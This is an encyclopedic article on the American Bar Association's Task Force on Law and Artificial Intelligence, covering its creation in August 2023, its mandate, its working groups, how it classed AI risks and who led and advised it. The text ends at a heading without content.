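# The American Bar Association Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence: founding, mandate and membership

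## How the task force came to be created, up to August 2023

The Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence was a group of lawyers, judges and technical experts within the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the United States. It studied how artificial intelligence (AI) was changing legal practice and how lawyers and courts should handle the risks. Mary Smith, the ABA's president for 2023–24, created it in August 2023, and Lucy Thomson, a Washington lawyer and cybersecurity engineer, chaired it. It published its final report in December 2025.

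### The ABA and its presidents

The ABA is a voluntary association of lawyers founded in 1878. In 2017 it had 194,000 dues-paying members, about a quarter of American attorneys. Its own profile, *Advocate for the Profession*, lists law school accreditation and model ethics codes among its main services. Each state decides whether to make an ABA model rule binding. The ABA does not license lawyers. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *American Bar Association*, it also has no formal authority to discipline them, although it influences the state bars that do.

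A proposal becomes ABA policy only if the House of Delegates approves it, according to the American Bar Association's *ABA House adopts host of new policies, including support for ethics code* (2023). The House had 591 members in early 2023 and meets twice a year. The ABA uses these policies to lobby and persuade. In February 2023, for example, the House could only encourage state and territorial licensing bodies to remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity from bar applications.

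ABA presidents serve for one year, from one August annual meeting to the next, and use the year to push their own projects. When Hilarie Bass took over in 2017, Legal News reported, she focused on legal education, homeless young people and the loss of experienced women lawyers, and the ABA set up a new 10-member commission. Smith's task force came about in much the same way. She wrote that she had created it in her letter at the front of its first annual report, the American Bar Association's *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024). The report also carries a notice that neither the House nor the ABA's Board of Governors had reviewed or approved the views in it. A president could therefore start such a body early in the term, but it could only give advice, and only the House could make any of that advice ABA policy.

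### ABA policy on AI before the task force

The House had taken up AI well before ChatGPT. It passed Resolution 112, which the ABA's Section of Science & Technology Law had proposed, on August 12, 2019 (Sensei Enterprises, *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, 2020). LawNext's *ABA Votes to Urge Legal Profession to Address Emerging Legal and Ethical* (2019) reported that the resolution urged courts and lawyers to address the bias, explainability and transparency of automated decisions, the ethical and beneficial use of AI, and the oversight of AI and the vendors that sell it. In February 2022 the House passed Resolution 700, on the software that courts use before trial to estimate the risk a defendant poses. It called on governments not to use such software unless the data behind it was transparent, public and validated as free of bias.

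Both resolutions concerned AI inside the legal system. Resolution 604, which the House adopted on February 6, 2023, at its midyear meeting in New Orleans, went further and addressed the organizations that design, develop, deploy and use AI in any field. The full text, the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023), contains three guidelines:

1. Those who develop, integrate, supply or operate AI systems should make sure that the systems remain under human authority, oversight and control.
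2. Responsible individuals and organizations should answer for the consequences of their use of AI, including any injury or harm that the law recognizes, unless they have taken reasonable measures to mitigate it.
3. Developers should make their systems transparent and traceable. They should do so by documenting the key decisions about the design and risk of their data sets, procedures and outcomes, while protecting the intellectual property involved.

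A final clause urges Congress, federal agencies, and state legislatures and regulators to follow the same guidelines when they write laws and standards on AI. In *American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, singled out this clause as the most significant part. That seems right, because the ABA has no power over software companies, and the guidelines could bind them only if a legislature or regulator adopted them.

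According to the report that accompanied the resolution, a court can hold something accountable only if it can be sued, as a human being or a corporation can. A robot or an algorithm is property and cannot be sued. If a company could blame its algorithm for a refused loan or a wrongful denial of bail, nobody would answer for the harm, so responsibility has to stay with people and legal entities. The report's examples include a hiring program, trained on the records of a mostly male workforce, that Amazon abandoned after finding that it discriminated against women.

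In the report, transparency means that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can understand and challenge the result. Traceability is more of an engineering requirement. As they work, developers should record a system's intended uses, the sources of its training data, the risks they assessed, the design trade-offs and the problems found in testing, so that investigators can find out why if the system later fails.

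The second guideline makes a large exception for organizations that took "reasonable measures," even if harm follows. The resolution does not define what is reasonable. The test is close to the ordinary standard of negligence, which leaves courts to decide the hard cases.

Thomson helped write the resolution, which came from the ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, a separate body of which she was a founding member. That body's co-chairs, Claudia Rast and Maureen Kelly, signed the report. The paperwork lists Thomson and the New York lawyer Roland Trope as contacts, and Thomson as the presenter to the House. She told the delegates that a broad group of AI experts from across the association had spent the past year developing the resolution, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023). Four other ABA bodies co-sponsored it: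 the sections for antitrust law, for tort, trial and insurance practice, and for science and technology law, and the standing committee on law and national security. The vote was unanimous, according to an ABA announcement that Legal News carried later that year.

The drafting took a year, so it began before most lawyers had heard of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt. Two of the co-sponsors voted to support the resolution on November 16 and 19, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The report's list of recent advances in AI includes self-driving cars, game-playing programs and fake videos, but not ChatGPT. The chatbot does appear in a footnote on client confidentiality, which cites an article published six days before the House voted.

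According to one of its footnotes, Resolution 604 did not purport to change lawyers' duties under their rules of professional conduct. Another footnote left intellectual property, algorithmic bias, access to justice and privacy for possible later resolutions. The resolution also gave lawyers little help in deciding whether it was safe to put a client's documents into a chatbot.

### Generative AI reaches lawyers and the courts

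Such questions became pressing within months. In her letter, Smith recalled a 2017 survey in which only 17 percent of 1,500 senior American business leaders said they were familiar with AI. She thought most lawyers probably did not expect to use it in their practice even a couple of years before 2024. She then named three events that had changed this.

ChatGPT was one of them. It let anyone produce fluent prose by typing a request, and much legal work consists of prose. The next came in early 2023, when GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, passed all three sections of the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test that many states share. Smith described it as the first AI to do so. This startled the profession, since new lawyers have to pass the same exam before they can practice.

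The last event was a warning about using AI in legal work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal district court in Manhattan fined the lawyers $5,000. He also dismissed the suit, because Mata had brought it too late under the treaty that governs injuries on international flights.

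In *AI and the Legal Landscape*, a letter to ABA members published in 2024, Smith quoted Castel's remark that there was nothing "inherently improper" about a lawyer using a reliable AI tool for assistance. Castel faulted the lawyers for submitting the fake opinions and then defending them, saying they had "abandoned their responsibilities." Smith made that phrase the basis of her letter, writing that the ABA's members must not abandon their own responsibility to guide the profession through the change.

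Demand for generative AI continued after the case, in which two New York lawyers were sanctioned over its use. When the ABA publicized its task force that August, Legal Dive noted that more than half of in-house legal professionals supported using generative AI for legal work. Three in five corporate counsel across several countries expected their outside law firms to use the latest AI. Thomson told Bloomberg Law, in *WilmerHale's Waxman, Ex-PTO Head Lee to Advise AI Task Force* (2023), that ethical issues seemed to be "top of mind" for law firms, especially the risk to client information.

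The New York State Bar Association formed an AI task force before the ABA did. *New York State Bar Association Task Force To Address Emerging Policy Challenges* (Alexander, 2023) reported its creation on July 17. One reason for it was a series of high-profile cases in which professionals, including lawyers, had relied on research fabricated by generative AI.

### The talks with Smith and the launch in Denver

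While Smith was still president-elect, Thomson and her colleague Laura Possessky began discussing with her an association-wide task force on AI and the practice of law, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*. It is not quite clear whose idea it was, because Thomson recalled that Smith asked them whether a task force would be a good idea, and that they were enthusiastic. "We spent several months working with her to figure out the parameters," Thomson said, along with who would take part and which issues they would explore.

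The date of the first conversation is not on record. If the several months of talks led up to the August launch, they probably began in the spring of 2023 or earlier, before Castel's order of June 22. The sanctions would then have made the case for a task force stronger and easier to explain, but would not have prompted it. Resolution 604 is a more likely starting point, at least for Thomson, who had spent the previous year working on it with largely the same group of ABA specialists.

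*ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, a post for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, made a similar connection. It described Smith as having accepted a challenge from Al Harvey, a delegate who had argued during the debate on Resolution 604 that the ABA needed a policy on AI to get "a seat at the table" when lawmakers took up the subject. The order of events fits this account, but the link is the post's interpretation. Smith gave a broader reason. The law firm Baker Botts' *New ABA Task Force Takes On Artificial Intelligence* reproduced her remarks to the *National Law Journal* that AI held great promise and potentially great peril for lawyers and society. She wanted a comprehensive look at its effects on legal practice, ethics, regulation and access to justice.

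Smith took over from Deborah Enix-Ross at the ABA's annual meeting in Denver in August 2023. In her speech there, she told delegates that generative AI would challenge democracy, and she announced two task forces, one on AI and one on American democracy. She made the announcement no later than August 10, when the Law Society of Ireland's *Law Society Gazette* reported the speech in *Democracy under threat, US lawyers told* (2023). The AI task force's first annual report also places the launch at the Denver meeting, as one of Smith's first actions in office.

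Smith had already told the delegates in Denver that the task force existed when the ABA issued its press release on Monday, August 28. The release introduced Thomson as chair and gave a fuller account of the task force's subjects and advisers. Most of the American legal press covered the task force only after the release, and Read (2023), in *ABA Launches Task Force To Study Promise, Peril Of AI*, wrote that the ABA had announced it that Monday.

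More than two years later, *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report* (So, 2025), an article in *Canadian Lawyer*, put the launch in May 2023 without giving a source. The ABA's date of August 2023 is better supported. Smith was not yet president in May, and an Irish magazine reported her announcement within days of the Denver speech. *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report*, an article on the same final report in the ABA's own magazine, the *ABA Journal*, also says the task force was created in August 2023. So's article itself describes two years of work that finished with the 2024–25 bar year. The ABA's bar year runs from one August meeting to the next, so that work would have begun in August 2023. The task force was probably being planned in May, which may explain So's date, but that is a guess.

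## What the task force was asked to do, and how it divided the work

When Smith announced the task force in Denver, she gave it a short brief. She wanted recommendations on AI's impact on legal practice, on access to justice, and on laws and regulations, the Law Society Gazette reported. The task force set out a fuller mission in its Year 1 report, which the American Bar Association published in August 2024. The mission had three parts:

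1. to address how AI affects the legal profession and legal practice, and the ethical questions that follow
2. to offer insights into developing and using AI in a trustworthy and responsible way
3. to identify ways of dealing with AI risks.

The ABA later added the mention of ethics, which was absent when the Federalist Society post of 2023 quoted the mission from the ABA's website. The addition probably only changed the wording, since the ABA had already asked the task force, in the August 2023 press release, to examine the ethical implications for lawyers.

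The first part of the mission is specific to lawyers, while the other two cover AI that anyone builds or uses, much as Resolution 604 did. The task force's job was to study and explain, and its mission did not call for drafting rules or legislation. Thomson told the ABA Journal in September 2023 that she expected to produce programs, podcasts, short papers and a curated collection of outside research. Laura Possessky, by then a vice chair, added that the task force would serve as a forum for discussion across the ABA.

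### The focus areas

The early lists of the task force's subjects differ in length, mainly because the writers counted differently. The press release, which Legal News ran as *ABA forms task force to study impact of AI on legal profession*, opened with a general charge to examine AI's impact on law practice and then listed five subjects. The ABA Journal listed six key issues because it counted the impact on the profession separately. The Year 1 report had eight chapters on separate subjects.

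| Press release, August 2023 | ABA Journal, September 2023 | Year 1 report, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on law practice (general charge) | Impact on the legal profession | The legal profession |
| Ethical implications for lawyers (general charge) | Not listed separately | Legal ethics |
| Risks and how to mitigate them | Risk management | Risk management and mitigation |
| Emergent issues with generative AI | Benefits and challenges | Challenges: generative AI |
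| Using AI to increase access to justice | Access to justice | Access to justice |
| AI governance | AI governance | AI governance |
| Legal education | Legal education | Legal education |
| Not listed | Not listed | The courts |

The courts were the main addition to the subjects in the press release, which had promised to make AI understandable to judges as well as lawyers but had not treated the courts as a subject. The task force had a working group on the courts during its first year. According to the Year 1 report, judges around the country had issued dozens of standing orders on lawyers' use of AI, with widely varying requirements. The task force thought many of these orders were vague and hard to comply with, and worried that they would discourage lawyers, and people without lawyers, from using the tools at all.

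Judges also had to deal with deepfakes, realistic but fake recordings, images or documents. Two of the task force's experts, the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer science professor Maura Grossman, proposed changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. If both sides agree that an item came from an AI system, the party offering it would have to describe the software and show that it gave valid and reliable results in that instance. A party claiming that an item is a deepfake would first have to show that the item is more likely than not fabricated or altered. The party offering it would then have to prove that its value as evidence outweighs its likely prejudicial effect. ABA Journal's *How is AI affecting courts and law practice* reported when the Year 1 report came out that the two saw no need for a higher standard of proof.

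The working groups closely matched the subjects. The task force had one each for law practice, access to justice, governance, generative AI, legal education, risk management and the courts, and another for communications. Although the task force called ethical concerns a priority, legal ethics had a chapter but no working group of its own, perhaps because the ABA already had a standing committee on ethics.

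Some of the subjects were much narrower than their titles. Under law practice, the task force wrote mostly about "extractive" AI, which answers questions from a fixed set of documents, such as the depositions in a trial, without searching the internet. Under access to justice, it started from an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. It hoped that generative AI would let legal aid lawyers serve more people and give everyone else usable legal information. It wrote that this would require the profession to train legal aid staff, publicize real examples of use, develop quality standards and keep the tools affordable. The legal education group surveyed law schools.

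The final report of December 2025 covered much the same subjects. The list in LawSites' *ABA Task Force AI Has Moved from Experiment to Infrastructure* (2025) adds the rule of law and drops the separate section on generative AI, which by then was part of nearly all the others.

### What counted as an AI risk

In the Year 1 report, the task force sorted AI risks into two classes. Design and development risks include cybersecurity, privacy, bias, and problems with accuracy, reliability and safety. Risks from use include intellectual property violations, unfair trade practices, fraud and disinformation. The task force also listed human oversight, accountability and transparency under use, presumably meaning the absence of these safeguards.

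Reliability is the easiest of these to measure. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who advised the task force, described a study in which he and his colleagues asked legal AI products realistic, difficult questions. The products made things up in 17 to 33 percent of cases, so a lawyer could not avoid the problem in *Mata v. Avianca* just by switching from ChatGPT to a tool sold for legal work.

Confidentiality problems, by contrast, can arise even when the software works as intended. A lawyer might paste a client's account of an unreleased product into ChatGPT and ask for a draft letter. Under the terms of use that the task force examined in 2024, OpenAI could use both the lawyer's text and the chatbot's reply to "provide, maintain, develop and improve" its services. The lawyer has therefore granted OpenAI a broad copyright license, but OpenAI has taken on no duty of confidentiality, so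 the client could lose trade secret protection for the product. The lawyer could opt out of having the text used to train OpenAI's models, but not out of the other uses.

If the text does go into training, parts of it could appear in an answer to a stranger, by accident or because someone designed questions to draw them out. The lawyer may also have broken a professional duty. Rule 1.6 of the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data* (Cook, 2026) explains that since 2012 the rule has also required reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure. The press release, as carried by Legal News, also mentioned the danger that the lawyer might inadvertently waive attorney-client privilege, which normally lets a client keep communications with a lawyer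 out of court.

The same few lines of text in this example raise both a privacy problem, which the task force listed under design and development, and an intellectual property problem, which it listed under use. The classes therefore work better as a checklist than as a strict division. A lawyer has to ask both how the vendor built the product and what its users will do with it.

As a partial remedy, some lawyers were already contracting by 2024 for tools that did not train on their prompts and whose vendors said they deleted the text after use. For losses that still occur, the task force suggested insurance: cyber insurance for data leaks, crime insurance for AI-enabled fraud, technology errors-and-omissions cover for copyright claims, and product liability cover for faulty systems.

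Neither class includes the possibility that far more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. That came up only in the final report, where several contributors warned that legal institutions could be unprepared for a sudden advance to human-level or superhuman AI, LawSites reported.

### AI governance and the programs on it

The press release defined AI governance as the role of laws and regulations, industry standards, and best practices. The definition had to be wider than regulation because in 2024 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI and no federal agency directly responsible for regulating it. The governance chapter of the Year 1 report covers laws elsewhere, including the European Union's AI Act. It also covers a Colorado law of May 2024, the first state law to put broad requirements on those who develop or deploy "high-risk" systems.

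For best practices, the task force set out five principles that most codes of "responsible AI" share. AI should serve human needs and rights, and people should answer for its effects. It should be safe and secure, and it should be fair. The people who supervise it and those it makes decisions about should be able to understand how it works. The task force admitted that these principles are aspirational, but it recommended that organizations follow them even where the law did not require it, partly to prepare for future rules.

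The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework falls between laws and principles. It offers voluntary guidance on what AI risk means, how to measure it and where to look for it. It also sets out what makes a system trustworthy, including reliability, safety, security, accountability and the management of harmful bias. Lawyers can use it to advise companies that have no specific AI law to follow.

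The task force's first webinar, on September 28, 2023, was about the framework. Cynthia Cwik, a vice chair, interviewed Reva Schwartz of NIST, who also sat on the task force's advisory council, about how organizations were putting the framework into practice. The framework remained important to the task force, and eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact* (2025) identifies it as a prominent model for trustworthy AI in the final report.

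Cwik held two more conversations on governance in the first year. The first was with Miriam Vogel, who chaired the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of experts that advises the president. On April 18, 2024, a panel that included a lawyer from IBM discussed lawyers' role in managing AI governance and risk. Cwik's second conversation, on June 13, was with Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that studied AI risks. The American Bar Association advertised it as a "fireside chat" on important developments in the field. Through these events, the task force brought lawyers up to date on standards and policies that others had written.

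### The review of terms of service

The risk management group was reviewing generative AI products to find the risks and limitations that vendors disclose in their own documents. According to the Year 1 report, these documents included terms of service, privacy impact assessments and "system cards", in which developers describe a model and how they tested it. The review was meant to show lawyers what they should know before using a particular product. It was still going on in August 2024, and the task force expected to issue a white paper in the bar year ending in August 2025.

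The white paper does not appear to have come out. Among the task force's products by December 2025, So lists the two annual reports, a book, the webinars, the law school survey and online resources, but on this subject notes only that the task force "addressed risk management." ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, an account of the task force's output by the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office, does not mention the white paper either. The working group may have used its findings in some other form.

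Lawyers still needed this information. Cook did a small version of the same exercise for a law review article in 2026, looking at two AI research tools made for lawyers. The terms for LexisNexis's Protégé were vague at first, but from the fall of 2025 LexisNexis assured users that it did not train on their prompts. Thomson Reuters removed the words "private and secure" from under CoCounsel's prompt box in early 2026. Cook could not find a clear statement of whether CoCounsel trained on prompts and inferred that it probably did. ChatGPT still kept prompts for training unless the user opted out. Because such terms change quickly, a white paper would have been hard to keep current, and the task force had no permanent staff role for updating it after the task force closed.

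### What the task force could not do

The task force could not speak for the ABA. Neither the House of Delegates nor the Board of Governors had approved the Year 1 report, so it represented only its authors' views, and not every task force member was an author. The final report did not make ABA policy either.

In 2025 the ABA adopted a policy calling for federal legislation against the use of AI to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission. Based on its policies, it now supports the No Fakes Act, a bill on that subject, according to the Governmental Affairs Office's account in the ABA Journal. The task force's own work with Congress was educational. It co-hosted an AI "crash course" for members and their staffs in 2024, and joined other ABA bodies in a webinar on deepfakes for congressional offices in 2025. But the task force could have some influence on the ABA's official statements.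 It commented on a draft of the G7 bar associations' statement on generative AI, which Smith signed for the United States in March 2024.

The ABA's best-known guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, came from the Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility, not the task force. The opinion, issued on July 29, 2024, is easy to confuse with the task force's Year 1 report, which appeared about a week later, covers many of the same duties and refers readers to the opinion. In the opinion, its first on generative AI, the committee tells lawyers to consider whether they are competent to use a tool, how to protect client confidences and whether they must tell the client they are using it.

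The committee went into more detail on confidentiality than the task force had. Lawyers should read a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and other contract terms before giving it client data, according to JD Supra's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools*. They should also consider leaks inside the firm, because a shared tool that learns from one client's documents could reveal them to colleagues working for another client, even if the firm has an "ethical wall" between the two matters. Courts have treated the ABA's formal opinions as persuasive when interpreting their states' conduct rules, but are not bound by them.

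The task force and Cook disagree about whether such guidance is enough. The task force thought the Model Rules, though not written for any particular technology, were comprehensive enough to allow responsible use of generative AI. Cook calls the ABA's response largely reactive and wants it to add to the Model Rules a system like the European Union's, which classifies AI by risk and adds data protection requirements. The task force has the stronger argument in principle, since Rule 1.6 plainly covers a lawyer who pastes client secrets into ChatGPT. But Cook's criticism is fair in one respect, because the rule does not help a lawyer work out which products are safe to use.

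## Who led, served on and advised the task force

Lucy Thomson, the task force's chair, had prosecuted white-collar crime and litigated civil rights cases at the US Department of Justice and worked as a senior principal engineer at CSC, a global technology company, according to an author biography on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. She has a law degree from Georgetown and a 2001 master's degree from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Her profile at the American Law Institute, which elected her a member, also lists work as a government information system security officer. She worked on US elections for more than a decade, dealing with security problems in voting equipment, according to the D.C. Bar's short biography, *Lucy L. Thomson*.

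By 2023 Thomson ran Livingston PLLC, a Washington law firm she had founded. One of her specialties was bankruptcy. When a bankrupt company tries to sell its customer records, a consumer privacy ombudsman assesses the sale. Thomson had been the ombudsman in 35 federal cases, including that of Celsius Network, one of the largest cryptocurrency bankruptcies, and had overseen what happened to more than 350 million consumer records. When the task force later looked at ChatGPT's terms of use, it faced a similar question about what a company may do with information that people gave it for another purpose.

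Thomson had also sat in the ABA's House of Delegates since 2004 and chaired its Section of Science & Technology Law in 2012–13. She had co-written Resolution 604 and three earlier resolutions on cybersecurity, including one about elections. In the launch announcement, as Legal News carried it, Smith called her an "outstanding choice" and praised her grasp of the legal and technical issues in emerging technologies, her experience in law enforcement, business and government, and her record as an ABA leader. That record probably mattered a good deal, because the task force depended on other ABA bodies for much of its expertise.

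### Members, council and advisors

The task force had three tiers: members, an Advisory Council and Special Advisors. The ABA Journal reported that in September 2023 it had 17 members, 13 people on the council and seven Special Advisors, a total of 37. The Year 1 report, which the American Bar Association published in August 2024, lists 19 members, 24 people on the council and the same seven Special Advisors, a total of 50.

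Almost all the growth was therefore in the council. The council may have grown partly because the task force added the courts to its subjects, since the 2024 list identifies seven of the 24 council members as judges, three sitting and four retired. None of the 19 task force members has a judge's title.

The council's job was to gather views and advice. When Darrell Mottley joined it for a one-year term, his law firm, Banner Witcoff, announced that he and the other members would consult industry experts, think tanks, universities, government and other parts of the ABA, and then recommend best practices (*Darrell Mottley Appointed Member of the Advisory Committee*, 2023).

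In practice, the distinction between members and council was not strict. Judge Scott Schlegel and retired judge Herbert Dixon sat on the council but also helped lead the working group on the courts. The Year 1 report calls retired judge Paul Grimm a task force member in one place and lists him under the council in another.

People outside these tiers also helped. ABA sections and divisions sent liaisons, and a group of business lawyers from the Young Lawyers Division worked with the task force on model contract terms for organizations adopting AI. Joseph Gartner, the director and counsel, headed the small ABA staff that supported the task force. The Year 1 report also thanks 25 people who spoke at webinars or contributed to reports. One was Margaret Hagan of Stanford Law School, who had proposed criteria for judging AI tools' answers to people facing problems such as an eviction notice or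 a debt lawsuit.

### The vice chairs and the working groups

Thomson began with three vice chairs: Cynthia Cwik, Laura Possessky and James Sandman. According to Akademibokhandeln, Cwik had practiced for two decades at the law firms Latham & Watkins and Jones Day, where she litigated, arbitrated and mediated disputes, many of them about science, technology or health care. She then studied AI and corporate governance as a fellow at Stanford and in 2022 co-wrote a work on AI, trustworthiness and litigation. Possessky was vice president of business affairs and assistant general counsel at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Sandman was president emeritus of the Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974 to fund civil legal aid.

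By August 2024 the task force had two more vice chairs, Ted Claypoole and Roland Trope. Trope, like Thomson, had been a contact for Resolution 604. Every vice chair also ran or helped to run at least one working group. Ruth Hill Bro led the liaison with other ABA bodies.

| Working group | Chair or co-chairs in 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Practice of law | Ted Claypoole |
| Access to justice | James Sandman |
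| Governance | Cynthia Cwik |
| Generative AI challenges | Cynthia Cwik |
| Legal education | Cynthia Cwik |
| Risk management and mitigation | Roland Trope |
| AI and the courts | Maura Grossman, Scott Schlegel and Herbert Dixon |
| Strategic communications | Laura Possessky and Ruth Hill Bro |

Sandman's appointment made sense because he had led the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. He also co-wrote a chapter on AI and access to justice for the book that the Section of Science & Technology Law produced with the task force in 2024. Two judges and a computer science professor led the courts group, the only group without a vice chair at its head. Cwik had the heaviest load, with three of the eight groups and the interviews on AI governance.

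Of the four people who first led the task force, Thomson and Cwik were past chairs of the Section of Science & Technology Law and Possessky was its current chair. The section had backed the ABA's AI resolutions of 2019 and 2023. The task force's membership fits Smith's description of it as bringing together lawyers and judges from across the ABA, but much of its leadership came from a circle of specialists who had worked on technology law for years. This probably helped it start quickly, with its first webinar held within two months of the Denver meeting.

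### The Special Advisors

The seven Special Advisors were the best-known people connected with the task force. Bloomberg Law named two of them, Seth Waxman and Michelle Lee, but not Thomson, in the headline of its story on the launch. Miriam Vogel chaired the National AI Advisory Committee, and Daniel Ho and Trooper Sanders were members. The other four advisors had held senior federal posts.

The table lists their positions as Legal News reported them at the launch, and the subject each covered in the Year 1 report a year later.

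| Special Advisor | Position in August 2023 | Subject in the Year 1 report |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Chertoff | Co-founder and executive chairman, the Chertoff Group; former secretary of homeland security | Deepfakes, and rights in a person's voice and image |
| Ivan Fong | Executive vice president, general counsel and secretary, Medtronic; former general counsel, Department of Homeland Security | Guidance and testing for digital legal assistants |
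| Daniel Ho | Professor, Stanford Law School; associate director, Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence | Performance benchmarks for legal AI |
| Michelle Lee | Founder and CEO, Obsidian Strategies; former director, US Patent and Trademark Office | Intellectual property |
| Trooper Sanders | CEO, Benefits Data Trust | Whether organizations are ready to use AI safely |
| Miriam Vogel | President and CEO, EqualAI | Lawyers' role in AI governance |
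| Seth Waxman | Partner, WilmerHale; former US solicitor general | Lawyers' competence with AI |

At the launch, Chertoff talked about disinformation and the use of AI in information warfare. In the Year 1 report, he discussed a dispute between the actress Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI. Johansson said that she had declined to voice an assistant for ChatGPT and that the company then adopted an artificial voice that sounded identical to hers. Chertoff thought such cases would depend partly on whether a company had lawful access to the recordings behind the voice, under privacy, copyright and publicity law. Courts would also have to decide whether the copy was close enough to the original to support a claim of appropriation. He expected digital copies of people to become an issue in election campaigns too.

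Fong and Ho both wanted more testing. Fong wrote about digital legal assistants, which can condense large amounts of information and draft legal documents. He expected these assistants to take over some of legal professionals' work and, as they improved, to give competent legal advice in at least some fields. In the meantime, he wanted courts and bar associations to produce guidance faster and to develop testing protocols to protect the public from immature products.

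Ho, who had tested how often legal AI products make things up, explained why lawyers knew so little about such failures. Developers of general AI systems compare them on shared benchmarks, which he credited with driving much of the field's progress. Legal AI, he said, had nothing similar and was "remarkably opaque." He called on law firms, bar associations, academics and technology companies to develop requirements for transparency and benchmarking. Such tests would help lawyers choose a product in ways the ABA's conduct rules do not, but they would measure its accuracy, not how it handles client secrets.

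Vogel and Sanders, colleagues on the federal committee, differed in how much they expected from the law. Vogel pointed out that lawyers' clients were already using AI to hire people and talk to customers, and perhaps to approve mortgages. She wanted lawyers to make sure these tools complied with new laws, and to find ways to apply existing consumer protection, civil rights and financial laws. Sanders thought that much of what keeps AI safe lies outside law and policy, in the conventions of everyday life. He also wanted lawyers to help build a healthy culture inside the organizations they advise. His point is harder for a bar association to act on, but it suits the task force, which could only inform and persuade.

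Lee and Waxman wrote in more general terms. Lee was concerned that generative AI can now help produce creative works and even inventions, so the rules on who owns them and what counts as infringement will affect people's incentives to create and invest. Waxman, who co-chaired WilmerHale's appellate and Supreme Court practice, according to the firm's *Seth Waxman Joins Other Prominent Lawyers As Special Advisors*, wrote that everyone would have to adjust their conduct and expectations.

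It is hard to tell how much the Special Advisors influenced the task force. According to the Year 1 report, the task force relied on their insights to decide what to focus on. But the press release that introduced them already included most of the subjects it would study, so any influence they had on that choice would have come before the launch or been fairly small. All the advisors except Chertoff and Fong also took part in *AI: The New Frontier*, a speaker series for ABA members on the future of legal practice, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and developments abroad.

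### The range of expertise

In its Year 1 report, the task force described its 50 people as leading AI and legal experts who all had "deep technology experience," and said many were computer scientists or engineers. Possessky had similarly told the ABA Journal in 2023 that many of those involved had technical or scientific backgrounds as well as legal ones. Thomson and Grossman fit that description, and the choice of Reva Schwartz of NIST for the council is consistent with it. The claim about all 50 is harder to check because the report lists the names of the members and the council but not their jobs.

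The task force drew on people from many parts of the legal world. Its members included Ruth Okediji, a professor at Harvard Law School, and the council included the legal academic Andrew Perlman. Judges made up more than a quarter of the council. Fong and Possessky brought the perspective of in-house lawyers at large organizations, and several of the Special Advisors had worked in the federal government.

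None of the seven Special Advisors worked for a company building the most capable AI models in August 2023, although Lee had earlier held posts at Google and Amazon Web Services. None was a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, or in the safety of the most advanced models. The same is true of Thomson and the first three vice chairs. Ho's work came closest to this research, but his study measured the errors of products already on sale to lawyers. One of the other members may have had such a background, as the lists do not rule it out.

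The task force brought in a guest, Elizabeth Kelly of the US AI Safety Institute, to address the safety of advanced AI. Cwik had interviewed her, and the Year 1 report lists her among its 25 outside contributors. Relying on a guest for this topic was reasonable for a body whose main job was to advise lawyers about tools they were already using, and it fits the Year 1 report's list of AI risks, which left out catastrophic risk.

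### Changes in the second year

The membership in 2024–25 is less clear. LawSites and eDiscovery Today do not name the chair in their accounts of the final report, so it is not certain that Thomson led the task force throughout, though there is no sign that anyone replaced her.

Lisa Lifshitz, a technology lawyer, probably joined the task force in its second year. Her law firm, Torkin Manes, announced her one-year appointment in an undated notice, *Lisa R. Lifshitz appointment to the ABA Task Force*. The Year 1 report thanks her only as an outside contributor, which suggests she was appointed later. She also co-chaired a subcommittee on robotics and AI in the ABA's Business Law Section.

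eDiscovery Today names two federal judges, Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez, in the working group that wrote the task force's guidelines for judges, along with Grossman, Dixon, Schlegel and Samuel Thumma. Unlike the other four, Goddard and Rodriguez are not on the original 2024 lists, and they may have joined only for that project.

Similarly, Thompson Coburn's *Matt Braunel, Bill Bay Weigh In on ABA's AI Task Force Report* (2025) says that Matt Braunel contributed to the final report, but the firm does not describe him as a member. It says that William Bay, the ABA's president for 2024–25 and a partner at the same law firm, also contributed. Braunel warned that generative AI could make the quality of legal work more average, improving work that would have been poor and weakening work that would have been good.

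At least two of the original participants stayed involved. LawSites reported that Stephen Wu, who was on the council in 2024, appears in the final report as a task force advisor. Wu wrote in the report that lawyers would help to preserve the rule of law in the "development, use, and behavior" of AI systems. Okediji, a law professor, spoke at a September 2025 session on AI in the courts, and the program, the Sixth Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence in the Court and in Practice* (2025), still described her as serving on the task force. Departures are harder to trace because anyone with a one-year term could leave without an announcement when it ended.

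## How long it lasted: the planned term, the second year and the closure

The task force served for two bar years, from August 2023 to August 2025, and released its final report that December. The ABA probably did not plan it as a two-year project, although legal reporters were calling it one by the time the report came out.

### One year or two

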